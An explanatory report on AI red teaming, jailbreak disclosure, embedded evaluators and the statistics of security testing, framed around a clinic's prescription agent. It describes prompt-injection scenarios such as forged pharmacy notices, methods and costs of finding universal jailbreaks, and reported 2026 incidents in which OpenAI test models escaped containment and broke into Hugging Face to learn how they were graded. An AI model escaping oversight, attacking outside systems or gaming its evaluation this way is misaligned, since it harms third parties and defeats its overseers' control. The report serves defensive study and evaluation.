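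Automated testing also differs from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, because an automated tester can keep changing its attacks. People still set its goals, however, and even a good search cannot show how common a failure will be among real patients. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out to what extent they occur in regular use.

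### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

The term "red team" comes from war games of the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The American military later used red teams to challenge its own plans, and the National Security Agency began using them against classified computer systems in the 1980s. Researchers now disagree about which part of this history AI testers should follow.

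Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming. An attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the database, so testers who examine only one of them fail to imitate a real adversary. Sinha and colleagues also want AI testers to adopt cybersecurity's rules of engagement, threat modelling and procedures for reporting flaws.

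In a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams, all the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. Company practice may differ from the published research. Microsoft's red team, for example, tests both AI components and ordinary software.

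Some people argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and needs its own reporting centres and bounty programmes. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a few lines of code, but after more than a decade of research there is still no general remedy for altered images that fool classifiers. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has lasting flaws too. The internet's system for choosing routes between networks is insecure, but too many networks depend on it for engineers to replace it. They manage with partial fixes and layers of defence, and the same approach would work for prompt injection.

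A different criticism is that AI red teaming has become too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds the system. It divides a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement. Testing only the finished model comes too late for the questions a red team would ask at inception, such as whether the problem needs AI at all and how someone might misuse the system.

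Both papers call for testing whole systems and for AI testers to learn from cybersecurity. They disagree about whether red teaming has to involve imitating an adversary. Sinha and colleagues treat this as its defining feature, while Majumdar and colleagues think the cybersecurity field took over the term and made it too adversarial.

At the clinic, a team that follows Sinha and colleagues would be better at finding the forged notice and the reminder company's key, but it could easily miss the metformin case, which has no attacker. A team that follows Majumdar and colleagues might ask why laboratory results still arrive by post. Hazard analysis already covers that question more systematically, so the supplier gains little by calling it red teaming. The supplier would do better to use the cybersecurity methods for attacks and have the same testers imitate honest patients, as Microsoft's team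 does.

Better methods may not help if the organisation ignores its testers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They found that companies tended to discover subtle risks to vulnerable users only after release, and that organisational resistance and inertia weakened the testers' work. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the researchers recruited many through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It still gives the clinic a reason to ask who at the supplier can delay a release when testers object.

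### Bounties and the missing route for jailbreaks

Internal testers share their colleagues' assumptions, so companies also pay outsiders to find flaws. A bug bounty programme sets out which systems people may attack and what the company will pay for. The October intrusion at Anthropic came through such a programme. Bounties bring in many people with different skills, but mostly after release, and those people tend to work on whatever pays best.

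Outsiders who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be admitted to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They graded findings by criteria that researchers could not see. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they had been fixed.

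Anthropic handles jailbreaks for cyberattacks more openly than those for weapons. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over a cyberattack jailbreak, the company opened a reporting channel that anyone can use without signing an agreement. It pays nothing, but researchers can tell other affected developers and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the risk from weapons is no smaller.

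Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user report a harmful answer but not explain a method that produces hundreds of them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

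Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also fear liability, since a record of a known danger could help someone sue them. Their evidence for this motive is indirect, and they have a stake in the subject because Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secrecy has stronger support in the companies' published terms.

One proposal would adapt coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a software flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. Developers would publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already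 sends reports about AI into the center's process.

The main difficulty is that a jailbreak may have no complete fix. Publishing everything after 90 days could therefore reveal an attack that still works on several models. Sinha and colleagues recommend setting longer deadlines for such flaws and treating a general method of attack separately from each example of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret and let researchers describe the finding only in general terms. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a general description can still help a skilled attacker.

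### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside testers get access to models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave some of them early versions, including versions with fewer safeguards, and offered payment that did not depend on the results. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, still worked under similar terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

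Apollo Research, another evaluator, objects that testing the finished model comes too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the research model broke into Hugging Face's systems much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can examine models during training, read internal documents and question staff.

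In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, which will red-team models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the team's six members, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

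The first results showed how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

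A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A report on an unrepaired vulnerability might need even more redaction, because the details could help attackers.

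OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The terms differ between evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
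|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, with access similar to an employee's | Its conclusions, after any redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls during training, tests or staff use; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
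| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | One report, after redactions, with no results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

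The restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI's containment failures in July and September involved research models, so the public will learn least about the models that most justify having evaluators inside the company.

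Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the promise has not been kept. He also thinks that Goodfire, which will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is more like a contractor than an independent assessor.

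### A test plan for the prescription agent

Even a thorough evaluation at OpenAI or Anthropic would cover only the language model, so the supplier has to test the agent built around it. The plan below uses the requirements from the two previous sections.

| Stage | Technique | Requirement | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Code review and static analysis | Renewals go only to the pharmacy on file | An order can reach a pharmacy without passing the check |
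| Every new version | Scans of dependencies, model files and stored passwords | The supplier knows its components and protects the agent's credentials | A scan finds a serious known flaw, hidden code or an exposed password |
| Before connecting the parts | Fuzzing of the letter import | No metformin renewal while a newer letter remains unread | A damaged letter disappears instead of counting as unread |
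| Before connecting the parts | Evasion tests of the letter reader | The reader misses at most one in 1,000 letters with a kidney result | Poor scans or small alterations push it above that limit |
| Complete test system | Automated prompt-injection tests | Only the logged-in patient's record; only the pharmacy on file | The logs show another record or another pharmacy |
| Before release | Penetration test, including connected companies that agree | Only the logged-in patient's record | A tester reaches a second patient's record by any route |
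| Before release | Manual red teaming with a clinician and a pharmacist | No unsafe metformin renewal, and no patient left without tablets | An honest request leads to an unsafe order or an unanswered referral |
| After release | Reports from outsiders through a public contact address | All of the above | A report shows a repeatable failure |

The supplier should repeat the last four kinds of test when the model's developer releases a new version, even if the supplier's own code has not changed. The new model may follow instructions more closely, including those that an outsider has planted. After fixing a flaw that a test reveals, the supplier should add that case to the automated tests to detect the flaw if a later change reintroduces it.

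## What does a test result show?

Suppose the supplier completes its test plan and finds no unsafe renewals and no orders redirected by planted instructions. The clinic can use the renewal results to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes with honest patients, but the attack results don't show how often criminals will succeed, because criminals will look for messages that work.

### Average harm and worst harm

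A safety test estimates the average harm over the use that people expect. Let p(x) be the probability that case x comes up in ordinary use, and h(x) the harm the system does in that case. Then

Expected harm = Σ p(x) × h(x), summed over all cases x

Testers can't test every case, so they average h over a sample drawn from ordinary use. If h is 1 for a harmful renewal and 0 for any other, the average is the failure rate.

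A security test searches for the worst outcome that an attacker can reach with a given budget. Let c(a) be the cost of attack a, including the work of finding it, and let B be the budget. Then

Worst harm within budget B = max h(a), over all attacks a with c(a) ≤ B

The security formula contains no probabilities, because the attacker decides which case comes up. Suppose the agent sends an order to the wrong pharmacy only when a message has a particular odd layout, and one honest patient in a million would use that layout by chance. The flaw adds almost nothing to the expected harm, but an attacker who finds the layout can trigger the flaw every time.

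The results can also be wrong in different ways. A random sample may make the average harm look higher or lower than it is. A search for attacks can be wrong only by missing vulnerabilities, provided the testers judge each outcome correctly. A successful attack therefore proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed search shows only that these testers didn't find one with the time and methods they had.

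### The statistics of a clean record

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, statisticians find the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 cases |
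|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If there are no failures among the 100 patients in the first stage of Nolla's Utah pilot, the true failure rate could therefore still be almost 3%. With no failures among the 500 patients in the second stage, the upper bound is 0.6%. A single failure among n patients raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% for 100 patients.

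The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure and that the test cases resemble future ones. If the physicians noticed only half of the agent's mistakes, a clean record over 100 cases would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. If all 100 patients used the same laboratory, the test would provide little evidence of how well the agent handles other laboratories' letters.

For an attacker who can keep trying, even a low success rate may be enough. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

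1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. The table's second row uses the same calculation. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when each failure affects one patient and a pharmacist catches most of them, but it is much less so when a single success gives a criminal what he wants and his failed attempts have no consequences for him.

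Real attempts are often not independent. A model might always refuse one wording and always comply with another, so repeating a message that failed could be useless. But an attacker learns from the refusals and tries something else, which can make success more likely than calculated.

The 3/n bound fails against such an attacker because it applies only to the population the testers sampled. If they tested 500 messages from honest patients, the bound correctly limits the failure rate among such messages. But that sample would almost certainly not include the odd layout, and the attacker could still succeed every time. Testing 5,000 more messages from honest patients would tighten the bound but probably still miss the layout.

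Testers could instead draw attacks at random from a large collection. If they tried 500 and none worked, the bound would apply to an attacker who also picked at random from that collection, but not to one who knew which attacks to pick or who invented a new one.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, has tried to measure safety and resistance to attack on the same scale. Its jailbreak benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe, starts with 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and hate. The testers send each prompt to a model unchanged, and a second model judges whether the response breaks the benchmark's rules. Next, a program turns each prompt into several attacks, and the same judge scores the new responses. The main result is the difference:

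Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models whose weights anyone can download, without naming them. On average, 79.89% of responses were safe without attack and 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 20 percentage points. They also graded each model relative to a reference model. Under attack, 29 models fell by one grade, six fell by two and four kept the same grade. Five models that read both text and images had a larger average gap of 25 points, although they faced only two kinds of attack.

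A small gap does not always mean that a model is secure. A model that complies with every harmful request would have a gap of zero, because an attack could not make it any worse. The benchmark shows a milder case for sexual content, where the average gap was only 6 points, largely because just 59% of responses were safe before any attack. For hate, 89% were safe before an attack, and the average gap was 26 points. Goel and colleagues therefore report both scores as well as the gap, and a buyer should look at all three.

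The judge's mistakes also make the gap hard to interpret. The researchers checked it on 921 human-labelled examples to which they had applied the attack methods, and it marked 17.1% of the harmful responses as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful. If its error rates were the same throughout the attack phase, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have scored only about 70%, and the average score of 60% would correspond to a true score of about 81%. The judge must have been more lenient or more accurate on the unattacked prompts, since the average there was almost 80%. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge being harsher on responses to attacks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished benchmark.

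They also state that the grades do not measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The score gives every attack method equal weight, so adding weak methods makes a model look better. Suppose one method out of 20 always works and the rest never do. The model gives a safe response to 95% of the attacks, but anyone who knows the working method gets a harmful answer every time.

According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, a full version of the benchmark was due in the first quarter of 2026. In June, the MLCommons website still listed it as a draft, version 0.5. The draft can help a developer check whether a new safeguard narrowed the gap on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't help a customer choose a model because the results are anonymous.

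### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measures robustness in dollars. In July 2026 it compared four leading models that customers reach through the developers' servers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 360 harmful goals used in the tests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the goals were technical requests that experts had reviewed, and the other half were plainly harmful questions.

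The testers assembled attacks from 67 known techniques, which they could combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, they first ran each combination on eight goals per subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new goals, then ran those that passed this second round on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of a subject's goals counted as a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker can reuse for many requests.

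| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 for each subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 for each subject |

About 6% of random combinations of attack techniques broke Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the combinations an expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The success rate of random attacks can therefore be far lower than what a skilled person would achieve with the same techniques.

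The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the testers' spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. Many of those jailbreaks were variations on one idea, and an attacker also has to pay for enough trials to confirm that a method works reliably. When Timm and colleagues allow for both, they estimate between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four subjects where testers jailbroke it, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while the more careful method gives $206. The ranking of the models stays the same, but none of these figures is an exact price.

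The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working "across every domain we tested". But in the technical paper, a jailbreak counts if it works in a single subject, and the testers found none that worked for biology in Grok 4.5.

The figure of $14,200 comes from the 3/n bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that works is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. An attacker choosing at random would then need at least 333 attempts on average, and Timm and colleagues convert those attempts into dollars. Had they tried 2,000 combinations without success, the same calculation would have given about twice the price, although the models would have been no more secure. Because the figure is an average, some attackers would spend much less. If 0.3% of combinations did work, roughly one attacker in ten would find one after spending a tenth of the money.

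The bound can be used here because it applies to an attacker who searches the same pool at random. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on the model's answers. These take more resources to run, but they are often the most effective against well-defended models. The tests also involved only chat, so they don't show what an attacker could do with an agent that has tools.

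The automated judge also missed many successful jailbreaks. In a check of 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of them, while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of the harmless responses. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of goals would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% needed to count. In biology it missed a third, so even an attack that worked every time might score only 67%. This weakens the finding that no model had a universal jailbreak for biology. The finding is still some evidence, because the expert's combinations reached the 75% threshold ten times on the older Grok 4.3, and the judge's misses may have been concentrated in a few kinds of response.

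More judges would only partly help. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This removes false alarms, but it cannot recover a success that the first check missed.

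FAR.AI fairly describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues have good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked defences that other companies already used, but much weaker evidence about how long Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand a determined attacker. They also didn't measure how many legitimate requests each model refused, so a model that refused everything would have shared first place.

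### How long experts take

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets experts invent new attacks and measures how long they need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours to break the newer model's safeguards, and had to develop a new attack to do it. The finished attacks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%, so success rate alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

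Progress was uneven across models: breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 30 minutes on one recent model and about five hours on another. The time could also vary by subject. One model that took five hours to break on biology took 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A model with downloadable weights took about 20 minutes to break. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

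More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to the money and effort that companies put into safeguards.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". The same team might have found the second attack in three hours or in twenty, and the team's skill improves from one test to the next. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved.

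The testers also had advantages that an ordinary criminal lacks. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the team could test others separately. An outsider without this access would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need much longer than its experts. But criminals can spend weeks on a target, and they only need to find a weakness once.

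Later results do not show a steady rise in the time required. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours, because the earlier test covered biology rather than cyberattacks.

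GPT-5.6 resisted attacks no better before its release. Citing OpenAI's published safety documentation, Penligent, which sells security testing, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

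Some newer models may have no comparable figure. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI found universal jailbreaks in both generations. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's tests, so some of the difference may be due to real improvements. But AISI's experts could also study a particular safeguard and design an attack against it, while FAR.AI's testers ran the same 1,500 combinations against every model.

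A fixed test set gives every model the same test, requires few resources to repeat, and can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. For instance, Timm and colleagues found that the biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks or more in the other four subjects.

When a test uses a fixed list of attacks, developers can adjust their safeguards to those attacks. Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this by rewriting published attacks, because they expected developers to have blocked the original wording. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for the same reason, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the attacks are realistic.

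Some sets also omit whole kinds of use. The MLCommons draft focuses on short exchanges in English, so it may miss attacks that develop over a long conversation or use another language. In a study of 15 models, Cisco recommends reporting attack success rates for single messages and for longer conversations side by side, and having a person review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

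No public leaderboard includes the clinic's record system, ordering program or staff habits, which would be the most serious omission for the prescription agent. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still obey a forged notice about a change of pharmacy.

### Cost and success rate

Suppose an outsider tries to fool the prescription agent with forged renewal requests. If each attempt costs him c dollars and succeeds with probability p, then on average he pays

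Cost per success = c / p

With p = 1% and c = $0.50, he pays $50 for each success. If he can resell the drug for $300, the fraud is profitable. If the clinic then requires a verified account, each attempt also needs a new stolen identity, which costs $20. The model is as easy to fool as before, so the success rate is still 1%, but each attempt now costs $20.50 and each success $2,050. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would miss the improvement.

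Expressing a test result as a cost also lets managers compare it with what the attackers in their threat model could spend or gain. In the security formula, this cost is the smallest budget B at which the worst harm becomes unacceptable. Managers can't make the same comparison with a success rate of 4% unless they also know who attacked, how often and with what methods.

However, an estimated cost depends on who is searching, and a high cost for random search does not imply a high cost for an expert. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations had all failed against GPT-5.5, but AISI broke it in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000.

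The cost can also fall sharply after the first success. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next person can use it with little effort, as AISI's 10-minute result with a known weakness shows. Better AI tools may make expert labour cheaper too. On the other hand, FAR.AI's estimate includes only the price of using the models, and a real attacker might also lose accounts or attract the police after sending hundreds of requests for help with explosives. The developer's response matters as much as the initial cost, since a $3,000 jailbreak is worth much less if the developer blocks it the same day.

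Neither measure shows how much damage a successful attack would do. FAR.AI's judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but nobody tested whether the instructions would work. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Anthropic is developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that will assess what a jailbreak achieves as well as whether one is possible. Anthropic has published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company says no common standard exists.

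### Setting a release threshold

For safety, the supplier can start with the failure rate it is willing to accept and work out how many cases it needs. The letter reader must miss no more than one in 1,000 letters with a kidney result. By the 3/n rule, the supplier needs 3,000 such letters without a miss to support that claim with 95% confidence, or about 4,700 with a single miss. It should fix the number in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding letters until the result looks good enough.

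A security threshold should specify the attacker, the attacker's resources and the outcome to be prevented. For example, a clinic could require that two skilled testers who know the design and have three weeks cannot get a drug sent to the wrong pharmacy. This is better than requiring an attack success rate below 1%, which the supplier could meet by adding weak attacks to the test. The testers should have more time and information than the attackers the clinic expects, because there are few testers and many criminals may try.

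Some limits should allow no failures. The ordering program's pharmacy check is one, because the program follows a fixed rule and an attacker could repeat any order that got past it. It would be unrealistic to demand zero failures from the language model itself.

Developers of frontier models have a harder time setting a release rule, because requiring that a model have no universal jailbreak would have blocked every system that AISI had tested by December 2025. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard, and Cisco recommends holding back a model that has become weaker against the most effective attacks. Both rules help catch a decline from one version to the next, but a developer could meet them with a model that a competent attacker can break in an afternoon.

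FAR.AI's minimum standard is more useful for refusing a release than for approving one. If low-effort combinations of known techniques reliably break a model that could help with a chemical weapon, the developer has little excuse for releasing it, particularly when competitors already use defences that stop these attacks. However, the 75% threshold for calling an attack universal is too high for this purpose. Most people would consider an attack that works on 60% of weapons requests an emergency, even though it falls below the threshold.

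Experts who can adapt their attacks should then test any model that passes, searching for a minimum time that depends on the potential harm. If they find a jailbreak, the developer has to repair the general weakness and let them try again, because rerunning the old attack shows only that it no longer works. The developer should also test how quickly it can detect and block a new jailbreak after release. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, even a response within a day may be too slow, because the attacker can keep the answers he already has.

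## Do the two requirements conflict, and should one process handle both?

The supplier must meet a target failure rate for safety and withstand an attacker for security. Work on one goal often helps with the other, because an attacker can turn off a safety control and a badly behaved model can let an attacker in. But some measures improve one and worsen the other, so someone has to decide which to prioritize.

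### How one failure leads to the other

In 2017, attackers got into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later named Triton, on its safety controllers. These are separate computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. With the controllers disabled, the attackers could have caused an explosion that nothing automatic would have stopped. They apparently made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down instead, which exposed the intrusion. The controllers' failure rates applied only if nobody was rewriting their programs.

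The prescription agent has a similar weak point. Suppose its ordering program blocks metformin when a patient's kidney score falls below 30. An intruder who changed the limit to 3 would remove the protection for every patient, and the supplier's old test results would not show the change.

Lin and colleagues also describe the dependence in the other direction. A model that relies on whatever it reads has a safety flaw, since an honest patient could mislead it by accident, and an attacker can exploit the same flaw with a planted instruction. Repairs can also set off a cycle in which each fix opens a new weakness. For example, if the agent overlooked a doctor's note, the supplier might train it to follow notes from staff more reliably, which would also make it more likely to follow forged ones.

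### A locked door, an urgent patch and a secret

An electrically locked door can either unlock or stay locked when the power fails. If it unlocks, people can escape a fire, but an intruder can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, it keeps the intruder out but may trap people inside. Many buildings use doors that always open from the inside and stay locked from the outside, which works as long as the dangerous person is outside.

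Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The crew could enter an emergency code from the cabin to open the door if a pilot collapsed, but a person in the cockpit could override it. The designers included the override because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal the code.

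The clinic would face a smaller version of this problem if its login service failed on a Saturday. An agent that carried on without checking identities would be easy to attack, while one that stopped would leave some patients without tablets. Hospitals often use "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a record in an emergency without the usual permission, provided someone reviews the access afterwards. The clinic could similarly let a clinician issue three days' supply of most drugs, then check every such order on Monday.

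Security patches cause another conflict, because attackers may exploit a flaw within days while safety tests can take weeks. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers. Someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have drained the battery or changed the pacing, although there were no known attacks on patients. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.003% of devices to stop working completely:

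465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 pacemakers

Doctors could estimate the harm from the update but not the probability of an attack, so they couldn't compare two numbers. A good fallback makes the choice easier. If the prescription agent's software for opening attachments had a serious flaw, the clinic could stop accepting attachments that day, process the affected requests by hand, and install the patch after the supplier had repeated its safety tests.

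Openness helps outsiders find mistakes, but it can also help attackers. Lin and colleagues warn that transparency may reveal a model's vulnerabilities, and Tallam makes the same point about efforts to explain how models reach decisions. Anthropic had to choose how much to disclose in 2026, after its models broke into other companies' systems. It published the record of one incident and withheld the others to protect the companies involved. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's interpretation of that incident in detail, but for the others they depend on Anthropic and any independent investigators it admits.

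### The 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as an even more capable model. The models escaped through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

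Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday. They had carried out 17,613 recorded actions in about four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other changes, an alarm meant to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI had also had warnings. According to a discussion on ChinaTalk, models had broken out of their test environments at least twice before without leaving the company, and OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem.

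Safeguards against misuse then hindered the defence. Hugging Face's staff sent large numbers of the attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, Forkast reports. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own computers. Forlini (2026) reported the episode in *Fortune* the day before OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own test. Developers could reduce this conflict by approving security teams for access in advance, since few have time to apply during an attack.

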